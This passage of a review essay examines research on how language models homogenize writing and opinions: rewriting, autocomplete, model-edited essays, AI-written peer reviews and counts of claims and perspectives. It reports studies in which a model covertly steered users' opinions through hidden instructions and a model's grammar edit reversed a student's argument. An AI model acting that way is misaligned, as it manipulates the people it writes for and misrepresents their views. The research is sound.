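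The results also cast doubt on the similarity scores. Some of the classifiers used the same ada-002 embeddings that Sourati and colleagues used to compare meaning, and those classifiers also became less accurate. The embedding of a rewritten text can therefore stay very close to that of the original and still lose information about the author.

When a text had been rewritten, the classifiers more often mistook its writer for someone older, male, Democratic or less empathetic. The shift towards Democrats was especially large, at 1.35 standard deviations.

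The classifiers predict a speaker's party rather than their position on a bill, so this result doesn't show that Republican opinions were lost. The speeches date from the 1870s to the 2010s, and a model that modernizes old-fashioned phrasing might change the predicted party without changing the argument. It might also soften the argument. Distinguishing these two effects would require labels for each speech's stance before and after rewriting.

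In the third study, Sourati and colleagues looked at links between traits and particular kinds of words. In the original speeches, for example, men used fewer words for negative emotions than women did, by a quarter of a standard deviation. After rewriting, the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and no longer significant.

Some of the other reported losses are less convincing. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, and that between loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060. Both lost statistical significance but hardly changed in size. The link between neuroticism and negative emotion words was as strong after rewriting as before. Rewriting removes some personal markers and leaves others, and it isn't yet clear why.

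### Indian writers and American suggestions

Autocomplete makes suggestions while the writer is still choosing what to say, so it can affect both content and style, whereas a rewriting tool starts from a finished text. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied autocomplete in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, an experiment that Sourati and colleagues cite as evidence that writing with a model makes authors' styles more alike.

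The 118 participants, from India and the United States, wrote short texts on subjects that depend on culture, such as their favourite food, celebrity and holiday. Some wrote alone, while others saw short suggestions for continuing their sentences. Comparing both countries' texts with and without suggestions can show whether the two groups' writing becomes more similar and which group's writing changes.

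AI suggestions made the Indian and American participants' texts more alike, mainly because the Indian participants moved towards American ways of writing. They accepted about 25 per cent of the suggestions, compared with about 19 per cent for the Americans, but had to correct more of what they accepted, so the suggestions saved the Americans more effort.

The need for corrections is understandable, since the model tended to suggest pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. When an Indian participant typed "S" to begin the name of the film star Shah Rukh Khan, the model might suggest Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson.

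Participants could reject such suggestions, and someone who wants to write about Diwali is unlikely to switch to Christmas because autocomplete suggested it. But they might accept a generic description of Diwali, which is harder to notice. Phrases about family, lights and delicious food suit almost any festival, and can replace a particular ritual or dish that an American reader wouldn't know.

In this experiment, the loss of style and the loss of less common content occurred together. Both can have the same cause, because a suggestion that is likely for most writers tends to use common phrasing and common subject matter. Rewriting gives the model less opportunity to replace the content, since the writer has already written it.

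The experiment doesn't show that any opinion disappeared, because favourite foods and festivals are not positions on a disputed question. A researcher who labelled each text only by its subject would also miss the loss of detail, since Diwali would appear in both sets. To detect that loss, they would have to record details such as which prayers, sweets or family customs each writer described.

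## Essays whose position changes when a model writes or edits them

Sourati and colleagues did not label positions, so their results don't show whether rewriting changed the side a text argued for. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined both wording and position. It covered essays that people wrote with a chatbot, essays that models edited, and peer reviews for a scientific conference.

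### Money and happiness

In the first study, 100 native English speakers in the United States were each asked to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Of these, 45 were randomly assigned to write alone. The other 55 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked.

Of the 55 people, 12 refused to let the model write any of their essay. Another 16 said it had written less than 40 per cent of the text, and mostly used it for information or feedback. The remaining 27 were heavy users. Abdulhai and colleagues sorted people into these groups before analysing the results, using the participants' own estimates and the chat transcripts.

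A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay was for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than in the control group.

The 68.9 per cent is a relative increase, not the share of essays that changed position. If the reported t-test (t = −2.44 with 69 degrees of freedom) compares the shares of neutral essays directly, working back from it gives roughly 42 per cent for the control group and 71 per cent for heavy users. That would be about 19 of the 45 control essays and 19 of the 27 heavy-user essays. At the control group's rate, the heavy users would have written about 11 neutral essays, so the effect amounts to about eight essays.

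The starting share also determines whether the change reduces diversity. The table applies the same relative increase to two starting shares, assuming that "for" and "against" are equally common.

| | Neutral | For | Against | Effective number of stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group (estimate) | 42% | 29% | 29% | 2.95 |
| Heavy users (estimate) | 71% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 2.23 |
| Invented group with few neutral essays | 10% | 45% | 45% | 2.58 |
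| The same group after a 68.9% increase | 17% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 2.80 |

Based on the estimated shares, the increase in neutral essays makes the set less varied, although all three stances are still present. If neutral essays had been rare to begin with, the increase would have made the set more varied.

The heavy users' essays also differed in wording from the control group's, with about half as many pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives. Heavy users relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the others, while the light users' essays were spread out much like the control group's.

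Wording, kinds of argument and stance therefore all changed in the same group of people. But this doesn't show that a single essay's wording indicates its stance, since an impersonal essay full of statistics can still answer the question with a definite no. Testing that would require checking whether the heavy users whose wording was closest to the model's were also the ones who stayed neutral.

### Who used the model heavily

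Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money has more reason to let a model write the essay, and might also have written a neutral essay without it. The same could be true of someone who wanted to finish quickly.

Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the light users were neutral as often as the control group, the estimated shares imply that 56 per cent of the 55 would be neutral, compared with 42 per cent of the control group. If access had no effect, a gap that large would still occur about 16 per cent of the time in groups of this size.

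The light users' essays also offer a check on self-selection. If access had no effect and undecided people simply became heavy users, only about four of the 28 light users can have written neutral essays for the overall share to stay at 42 per cent. A share of neutral essays among light users close to the control group's would count against self-selection. The significance test Abdulhai and colleagues report for stance compares only the heavy users with the control group.

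They conclude that the model-generated essays fail to convey people's actual opinions, but they did not ask participants for their opinion about money before the writing task. The first questionnaire covered attitudes to AI and writing habits. Afterwards, heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was, but rated them as less creative (p = 0.039) and much less in their own voice (p < 0.001). The voice ratings don't settle the question, because an essay can express the writer's opinion in someone else's voice.

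The result is also statistically fragile. Abdulhai and colleagues give p = 0.017 for the main comparison in one place and p < 0.036 in another, and only the first matches their t-statistic. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but on the estimated counts, p would rise to about 0.09 if GPT-4o had judged two of the heavy users' 19 neutral essays to be for or against. A judge that tends to read formal, qualified prose as neutral could easily make two such mistakes.

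### A lost opinion or a more careful one

Many people would answer the question about money with "it depends". They may believe that money relieves hunger but can't mend a marriage, which is a definite opinion. The label "neutral" groups them with people who can't decide or don't want to say.

Some essays in the appendix are hard to sort. One person writing alone argued that money brings happiness when it pays for food, a safe home or medical care, but not when people want it to look rich. A judge could reasonably call this either a qualified yes or a neutral answer.

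Another participant, a light user, concluded that money may not cause happiness but that people may need some financial security to enjoy life. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this essay as neutral. The writer had already made both points in the draft they showed the chatbot, so the model did not introduce the neutral position.

A third participant's chat suggests how a model could change an essay's position. The participant asked how money leads to happiness. GPT-4o mini's answer described the relationship as "complex and multifaceted", listed seven benefits of money, and ended with the caveat that happiness levels off above a certain income and also depends on values and relationships. The participant used several of the benefits in an essay arguing that money can certainly lead to happiness. Someone who had copied the whole answer would have submitted a much more neutral essay, even though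 the participant had asked for arguments on one side.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the writer thought beforehand. If someone firmly believes that money brings happiness and submits a neutral essay, their opinion is missing from the set of essays. But if they had never considered the question and found the model's qualifications convincing, the neutral essay reflects their new opinion, which may be better considered than their first reaction.

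Neutral texts also matter more in some settings, such as letters to a council about closing a street. A letter that covers both advantages and disadvantages may give the council more reasons to consider than a one-sided letter. But if a model turns most of the opponents' letters into balanced ones, the council may read every objection and still not learn how many residents oppose the closure.

### Essays on self-driving cars

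In their second study, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection by comparing human and model revisions of the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students had written essays for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each of which revised the drafts.

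To find out how much each revision changed the vocabulary, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. If a word makes up a share pᵢ of the first text and qᵢ of the second, and mᵢ is the average of the two shares, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ).

The divergence between two texts is 0 if they use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Changing "The shops will lose customers" to "The shops will gain customers" gives a divergence of 0.2. Changing the original sentence to "Traders can expect their takings to fall" gives 1, although the opinion stays the same.

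Most of the students' own revisions had a divergence between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku's revisions averaged 0.476 with a general instruction to revise the essays. GPT-5 mini changed the vocabulary the most, with many essays above 0.7.

These figures measure the distance between a draft and its revision, not lexical diversity. A set of essays could be as varied as before even if most of the words in every essay changed.

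The models also changed essays a lot when told to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". Abdulhai and colleagues call this a request for "minimal" edits, but most people would take it as permission to change nearly every sentence.

The instruction to revise for grammar was a better test of light editing, and it had much smaller effects. Without the expert's comments, Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted the essays' embeddings by 0.039 on average when it revised for grammar and by 0.347 when it followed the "minimal" instruction. For GPT-5 mini, the shifts were 0.051 and 0.240.

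When measured with another encoder, the grammar revisions were about three times as large with the expert's comments added, rising from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments also covered claims, evidence and reasoning, which gave the models a reason to change the content as well as the grammar. People who paste in a finished letter and ask only for grammar fixes would probably see smaller changes.

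Even so, one of the grammar revisions reversed part of an argument. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which contradicts the essay's conclusion. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but removed the "perhaps" and added that this was only until the country could introduce the cars efficiently. A judge who looked only at the conclusion might still label the essay as against self-driving cars and miss the reversal.

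In another essay, a student supported self-driving cars but first listed four objections, including that the technology would take profits from other parts of the economy and that it can't handle some decisions. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the support but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. A count of stances would not detect that the economic objection was removed.

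Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models moved the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. They base this on examples like these and on embeddings, and don't report how many of the 86 essays were for or against the cars before and after revision. Their first study counted stances, but it compared self-selected groups. The second study's comparison is fair, and labelling the stances in the three models' revisions and the students' own would add the missing count.

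The embeddings can't show whether the essays' positions became more alike. The students' revisions moved their essays small distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them far in a common direction. But if every essay moves the same distance in the same direction, the distances between the essays don't change. The common direction may also reflect a more formal style. One of the encoders, MiniLM-L6, predicted people's agreement with comments only slightly better than chance in Blair and colleagues' tests.

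### Different reasons in peer reviews

In the third study, Abdulhai and colleagues looked at peer reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers are researchers who recommend accepting or rejecting submitted papers, and they have a professional reason to write carefully. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 21 per cent of about 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated.

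Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that Pangram attributed entirely to a model, so both groups of reviews cover the same papers.

The average score was 4.43 in the model-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The difference is 0.30 points, or about 7 per cent, not the full point given in the paper's summary or the 10 per cent given in its results section. Reviewers could give only 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, so a gap of this size would result if about one review in seven had given a score one step higher.

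GPT-4o also labeled up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review, using a fixed list. The next table gives some of the largest differences, as percentages of the maximum possible number of labels.

| Criterion | Human reviews | Model-written reviews | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 5.76 | 3.89 | −32% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 0.62 | 1.46 | +135% |
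| Clarity, as a weakness | 4.62 | 1.93 | −58% |
| Writing and presentation, as a weakness | 4.01 | 1.37 | −66% |
| Generalization, as a weakness | 3.57 | 6.08 | +70% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 1.08 | 2.28 | +111% |

The model-written reviews mentioned unclear writing much less often than the human reviews did, and more often mentioned doubts about whether a method would work in other situations or on a larger scale. Their criticisms were still about as varied. Across the 15 kinds of weakness that Abdulhai and colleagues list, the effective number of kinds is 10.1 for the human reviews and 10.4 for the model-written ones.

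That figure barely reflects the decline in the rarest criticisms. Complaints about a paper's relevance fell from 0.09 to 0.01 per cent of the possible labels, and those about its motivation from 0.26 to 0.09 per cent. Like the two opponents among 100 letters, both were too rare to affect the effective number much.

It is not clear how much of this the models caused. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, the conference forbids AI-generated reviews, and reviewers who submitted them anyway may be less thorough or more generous than the others. Some may have chosen the score themselves and had a model write only the justification. Pangram's errors could also distort the comparison, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

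### Assistants set to favour one side

GPT-4o mini was not instructed to steer the essays about money towards any position. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) found that an assistant that does favour one side can shift users' opinions towards that side.

In one experiment, 1,506 people in the United States replied to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Of these, 507 were randomly assigned to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 to write with one that opposed it. When writers in the two assisted groups paused for three quarters of a second, GPT-3 suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions directed the model to support one side, and 86 per cent of the full sentences it suggested did so.

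A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence of the replies. People who judged the same sentence agreed 84 per cent of the time. Compared with replies written without an assistant, sentences in favour of social media were about twice as likely with the favourable assistant, as were critical sentences with the critical assistant.

These figures come from a logistic regression, so "twice as likely" probably refers to odds. In that case, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28 to about 44 per cent rather than to 56. In the next table, the shares with an assistant are estimates based on these odds and the average opinion in each group. They exclude sentences that argued both sides or neither.

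| | Favourable sentences | Critical sentences | Effective number of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 28% | 38% | 1.98 |
| Favourable assistant | about 44% | about 25% | 1.92 |
| Critical assistant | about 16% | about 55% | 1.70 |

Both assistants changed people's writing by about half a standard deviation, but their estimated effects on diversity differ. The favourable assistant made the less common side the more common one, which left the two sides almost as balanced as before. The critical assistant strengthened the side that was already more common, so diversity fell more. A large shift in opinion can therefore reduce diversity only slightly. Neither side disappeared with either assistant.

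The writers accepted no suggestions in 63 per cent of their sentences, and only 11.5 per cent came entirely from the model. Those who finished quickly moved further towards the model's side, but the effect was still about a third of a standard deviation among people who took four to six minutes. These averages include everyone who had an assistant, even the quarter who accepted no suggestions, whereas the comparison in the essays about money was between heavy users and the control group.

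In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The effects on survey answers were about a fifth of a standard deviation in both directions, less than half the size of the effects on the writing, so some people may have written things that they did not quite believe. Few noticed a bias, and even among those whose opinion the model contradicted, only 30 per cent disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

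Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because many people have no strong opinion on it. A follow-up, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), used more divisive questions in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardized tests in education and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026.

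Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that people's opinions moved towards the model's side, both in their writing and in a later survey, and that most people did not notice the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed opinions more than reading prepared arguments did, and that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the change. If new information were the only cause, reading the arguments should have changed opinions about as much. The researchers' explanation is that people are partly persuaded by what they write themselves.

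Opinions can converge in this way without a fall in lexical diversity. Jakesch and colleagues fixed the side the model argued for but varied its wording by using fairly high randomness and penalizing repeated words. Each suggestion also continued the writer's own text, so people who began differently would tend to see different suggestions. With the critical assistant, one person might write about bullying and another about false news.

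This resembles version B of the ten letters about a street, where opponents changed sides in their own words. It is only a possibility here, because Jakesch and colleagues did not measure lexical diversity. Their model settings discourage repetition within a text more directly than repetition between texts by different people, and they cite earlier research in which people used more standard phrases when they wrote with a model. Both phrases and opinions could therefore have become more alike.

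Opinions converge only if most people's assistants favour the same side. On a scale from −1 (critical) to 1 (favourable), the average sentence scored about −0.10 without an assistant, 0.19 with the favourable one and −0.39 with the critical one. If half a town used each assistant, the two halves would be further apart than if nobody had used one.

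## Counting distinct claims and perspectives in what models write

Researchers can count stances only when a question has opposing sides, and many questions people ask language models don't. For example, someone might ask for facts about the Berlin Wall or an impression of a novel. Researchers have split answers to such questions into small units of content and counted the distinct ones. They studied text that models write on their own, so their results describe the material available to people who write with a model, not how those people use it.

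### From answers to claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, revised 2026), Wright, Masud and colleagues tested 27 models dating from November 2022 to August 2025. They used 155 topics, of which 30 were general subjects, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and 125 were people and events, such as Nelson Mandela and the Partition of India, from 12 countries.

On every topic, each model answered the same 200 requests, such as "write me an essay about democracy", once without outside text and once with passages from web pages. This produced 1.7 million answers. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then split the answers, three sentences at a time, into 70 million single claims, or about 40 per answer.

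To count distinct claims, Wright and colleagues had to decide when two sentences make the same claim. Embedding similarity is a poor test of this. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a similarity of 0.94 with its negation and 0.81 with a sentence that calls him the father of quantum theory.

They grouped sentences by entailment instead. Sentence A entails sentence B if anyone who accepts A must also accept B. Two sentences make the same claim if each entails the other. Nobody can accept both a sentence and its negation, so the two go into different groups no matter how many words they share. Padmakumar and He's count of key points could group them together.

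Checking every pair among millions of claims would take too long, so the program takes one claim at a time. It uses embeddings to find the six most similar earlier claims, and a smaller model judges whether the new claim and each of these entail each other. The new claim joins the group of a claim it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. In a trial with ten candidates per claim, 98.4 per cent of the matches were among the closest six.

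A language model judged samples of the groups on how much information their claims had in common. It gave groups made using entailment 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.48 for groups based on embeddings alone. But entailment also wrongly left more claims out of groups. About 14 per cent of the ungrouped claims in the check belonged in an existing group, compared with 0.4 per cent when the grouping was based on embeddings.

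The standard for matching claims is also strict. "Traders can expect their takings to fall" doesn't entail "The shops will lose customers", because the same customers might spend less. The program would count two claims where most readers would see one objection. Stranded claims and strict matching both raise the count, so the count is better for comparing models than for measuring the number of separate ideas.

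### Comparing equally complete samples

Wright and colleagues calculated the effective number of claims for each model on each topic. Claims are harder to count than two or three stances because a model can make thousands of different claims about democracy, and no sample contains them all.

Suppose model A can make 100 different claims about a topic and model B can make 10,000, and each makes all its claims equally often. A sample of 1,000 claims from A contains practically all 100, while a sample of the same size from B contains only about 950 different claims. Counting the different claims in these samples therefore makes B look about ten times as diverse as A, even though B can make a hundred times as many claims.

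Ecologists solve this problem by comparing samples that are equally complete. B's sample covers about 9.5 per cent of what B can produce. A random sample of ten claims from A covers about the same share of what A can produce, and nine or ten of them are different. Comparing these two samples restores the ratio of 100 to 1.

In practice nobody has the full list of claims, so Wright and colleagues estimate a sample's completeness from the claims that are rare in it:

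C = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂],

where n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of groups with one claim, and f₂ is the number of groups with two. If 1,000 claims include 200 that occur once and 100 groups that occur twice, C is about 0.80. The next claim from that model would then have roughly an 80 per cent chance of repeating one already in the sample. Unlike coverage of views, this figure needs no reference set.

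For each topic, Wright and colleagues randomly removed claims from the larger samples until all the models had the same C. Their effective numbers therefore show which model is more diverse and by what factor, but not how many claims a model could make in total.

### A rise that stops short of a web search

Diversity increased from version to version in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI models, but not in Qwen. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the most diverse, with an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, more than five times that of GPT-4o from a year earlier.

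Web pages were still more varied. Wright and colleagues searched Google for the name of each topic, took up to 40 of the top results and split them into claims in the same way. The effective number was 3,110, 19 per cent higher than GPT-5's. The true gap is probably larger, because the web samples were often less complete than the models' samples and could not be made more complete.

Models' output was more diverse when they could draw on web pages (retrieval-augmented generation). A statistical model that adjusts for differences between the language models estimated the effective number at 940 from memory and 1,596 with retrieval, 70 per cent more. The gain depends on the variety of the pages, and that variety may shrink as language models write more of them.

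Larger models produced less diverse output. Medium-sized models scored 910, small ones 219 more and large ones 186 less. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so return to the same material when different people ask about a topic. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so GPT-5's high score isn't evidence for or against this pattern.

The small models may lead in diversity partly because they make more mistakes. The count includes false claims, so a model that credits Shannon with quantum theory gains a claim. Wright and colleagues say that diversity should be considered together with accuracy, but they did not measure accuracy. Shypula and colleagues had dealt with a similar problem in computer programs by counting only those that worked.

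Longer answers could also explain part of the rise over time. A long essay has room for unusual details after the obvious points. Comparing samples at equal completeness corrects for the number of claims in a sample, but not for how detailed each answer is.

### English and local knowledge

Wright and colleagues also examined whose knowledge is missing, which an effective number doesn't measure. For topics from eight countries, they compared the claims that models made from memory with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. In five countries, the claims matched a significantly wider range of content from the English articles than from the local ones. In no country did they match a significantly wider range from the local articles. Topics from the United States had the best match of all.

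A person who asks in English about the Gwangju uprising, a 1980 pro-democracy revolt in South Korea, may therefore get an account closer to the English article than to the Korean one. This comparison comes closer to measuring coverage of views than the effective number does, because it has a reference set. But the models answered only in English, so the results don't show what a Korean speaker would read. Also, if the English article is longer than the local one, it has more claims to match.

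Retrieval added the most diversity for general topics and for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Countries whose topics had more varied search results tended to gain more from it (a correlation of 0.73). Wright and colleagues searched from the United States, which may have favoured some countries' topics.

### Near-identical answers

A better-known result seems to contradict the rise in diversity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models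 produced the same nine words, starting with "Empower Your Journey".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a score of 0.8 is less striking than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point, though they now describe this as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

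The median similarity of those pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some of the similarity is therefore real, but much of it comes from answering the same question in the same kind of prose. It is unknown how similar people's answers would be, because neither team had a usable set. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

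They also had a language model label what each of 750 metaphors about time, from 15 mostly newer models, compared time to:

| Comparison | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Each of the 33 others | 6.0% or less |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers listed several metaphors. Those lists contained most of the rare metaphors. The effective number was 6.2 for all the answers but only 1.9 for those that gave a single metaphor. The river appeared in 90 per cent of the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected.

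Both findings can hold when one idea dominates and many others are rare. Suppose a model writes 100 essays about democracy, each with 20 claims. Ten claims are general statements that appear in every essay. The other ten are details, which an old model draws from a set of 50 and a new model never repeats. The effective number of claims is 45 for the old model and 200 for the new one. But any two of the new model's essays still share half their claims, as well as their subject, tone and layout, so their embeddings will be close together.

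In the four topics that Wright and colleagues illustrate, the largest groups of collected claims contain general statements, and the fifth-largest group is about half the size of the largest.

They also applied Jiang and colleagues' measure to their own answers, though with a different encoder, and most of the rise disappeared. Average similarity changed little over time except with Gemma 1 and GPT-5, and it showed no effect of retrieval or model size. Since the answers were the same, the difference in results must come from the measurement method rather than the choice of models or requests.

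Which measure is more appropriate depends on how people read the answers. Readers will find more distinct facts in GPT-5's answers than in GPT-4o's if they read many of them closely, but may notice no difference if they read only the opening of each.

For *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models 100 times to write about a famous physicist. The models named only about 6 per cent of the physicists on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. When the researchers asked ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they always got Euclid's, although there are about 200 known proofs. Counting distinct claims can miss this narrow choice of examples, because a model could make many different claims about Einstein without mentioning another physicist.

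### Facts that take no side

Kirsten and colleagues distinguish the range of valid answers a model gives from the range of groups and viewpoints it represents, and point out that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The same caution applies to the 70 million claims, because a claim such as "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" doesn't express a viewpoint that other people dispute.

The effective number of claims can rise even as a viewpoint disappears. Suppose a model's older essays on nuclear weapons sometimes argued that deterrence has prevented wars, and its newer essays drop that argument but add 500 details about warheads and treaties. The number can also fall while the range of viewpoints grows, if a model states fewer distinct facts but presents both sides.

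Mutual entailment separates opposing claims, but the count doesn't record that they are opposed. One claim for deterrence and one against it add as much to the count as two dates. Wright and colleagues did not separate facts from judgements or count how many claims supported each side, so their results show a rise in content diversity but leave open what happened to viewpoint diversity. Their general topics include same-sex marriage and affirmative action, and they have published the data, so others could label the claims on those topics by stance.

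### Many aspects of a book, few perspectives

Book reviews are closer to opinion, since every reviewer judges the book. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared five models' reviews of 100 books with reviews of the same books that readers posted on Goodreads. The human reviews date from 2017 or earlier, before people could have written them with a chatbot.

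They measured variety on two levels, aspects and perspectives. They split 1,000 human reviews of each book into sentences and grouped the sentences by embedding. Each group represents an aspect, such as the ending or how long the author took to write the book. They then described each review by how many of its sentences fell into each aspect, and sorted these profiles into five groups, which they call perspectives. A review mostly about the love story would have a different perspective from one mostly about the prose.

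The next table shows the share of aspects and perspectives in the human reviews that also appeared in the models' reviews. Other human reviews of the same books covered 97.6 per cent of the perspectives.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspects, plain request | 41.4% | 63.8% | 71.8% | 72.7% | 59.3% |
| Aspects, higher temperature | 51.9% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 83.8% | 74.4% |
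| Aspects, personas | 65.5% | 92.2% | 97.9% | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| Perspectives, plain request | 35.9% | 31.7% | 28.5% | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| Perspectives, higher temperature | 40.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 51.6% | 44.7% |
| Perspectives, personas | 50.4% | 38.4% | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.4% |

The contrast is clearest for Gemini. When it was given personas, its reviews of a book together mentioned nearly every aspect that people mentioned, but they fell into only a third of the perspectives, or fewer than two of the five. This can happen if each review discusses the plot, the characters and the style in similar proportions, while one person may write only about a disappointing ending and another only about a character who reminds them of their sister.

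The gap looks larger when measured by coverage than by an effective number, because the missing perspectives are the rare ones. Majer and colleagues also report entropy as a share of its maximum. If that maximum corresponds to five equally common perspectives, the effective number is about 2.2 for the human reviews and between 1.3 and 1.6 for the models' reviews. The human reviews are also concentrated in one or two perspectives.

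Sample size may account for some of the difference. The models wrote 100 reviews of each book, while Majer and colleagues set aside 500 human reviews for comparison. If the comparison used all 500, people had more chances to express a rare perspective. But a perspective found in 3 per cent of reviews would be missing from a random sample of 100 only about 5 per cent of the time, so the smaller sample would not reduce five perspectives to two.

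Review length is a more serious concern. Majer and colleagues define a perspective by the share of sentences about each aspect, but they describe their program as using the number of sentences. If the program did use the number, it would have separated long reviews from short ones, and a model that writes reviews of similar length would seem to have fewer perspectives than it does.

Their perspectives also capture a review's topic rather than its verdict. They grouped sentences by embedding, so praise and complaints could end up in the same group. One group includes both readers who recommend the book and a reader who couldn't see why it was on so many recommended reading lists.

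Star ratings measure verdicts better. In a subset of ten books, people's ratings averaged 3.52 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.30. GPT-4.1 mini's ratings were higher and more uniform, averaging 4.07 with a standard deviation of 0.57. Personas brought its average down to 3.48, close to people's, but raised the standard deviation only to 0.70. A model can therefore match people's average rating while leaving out most of the very high and very low ones.

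### What temperature and personas add

In the book study, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 increased coverage of aspects by 5 to 15 percentage points, but coverage of perspectives by only 1 to 8. A random change of wording can add a new remark without changing a review's overall focus.

The persona method described a different imaginary reviewer in each request. This raised coverage of perspectives by 15 points for GPT-4.1 mini and by 5 to 7 points for three of the other models, but lowered it by 4 points for OLMo 2 1B. No method brought any model's coverage much above half of the human perspectives.

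*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) checks these results using explicit opinions. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users on subjects like religion, gender and economic systems. Another model then extracted every statement that a person could agree or disagree with and discarded facts, practical advice and hedging. People checked 398 of the extracted statements and accepted 98.2 per cent of them.

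Yao measured the average distance between the opinions' embeddings. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives made almost no difference. A single sentence naming an occupation, such as elementary school teacher, increased the distance about two and a half times as much as the best of the simple alternatives.

More detailed personas added little variety. Three models gave less varied opinions when the description also included a name, age, race, gender and place of residence. Yao suggests that such details may lead a model to rely on stereotypes. Using more personas increased variety more than describing each one at length. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups of five, between 59 and 82 per cent of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another, compared with about 30 per cent for two random halves of ordinary answers.

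These results suggest that residents who tell a model who they are may get more varied letters than residents who all ask for "a letter about the street". But the opinions in those letters might not be the residents' own. A shopkeeper who favours closing the street could receive the objections that a model associates with shopkeepers. Yao measured the range of opinions, but not whether they are as common as in a real population or whether anybody holds them.

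Yao's measure also depends on embeddings, so it has the same difficulty with negation. One could instead extract opinions as Yao did and then group them by mutual entailment, as Wright and colleagues did with claims. This would count the different opinions in a set of texts, including those that differ by a single "not".

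## Minority opinions in AI summaries of public comments

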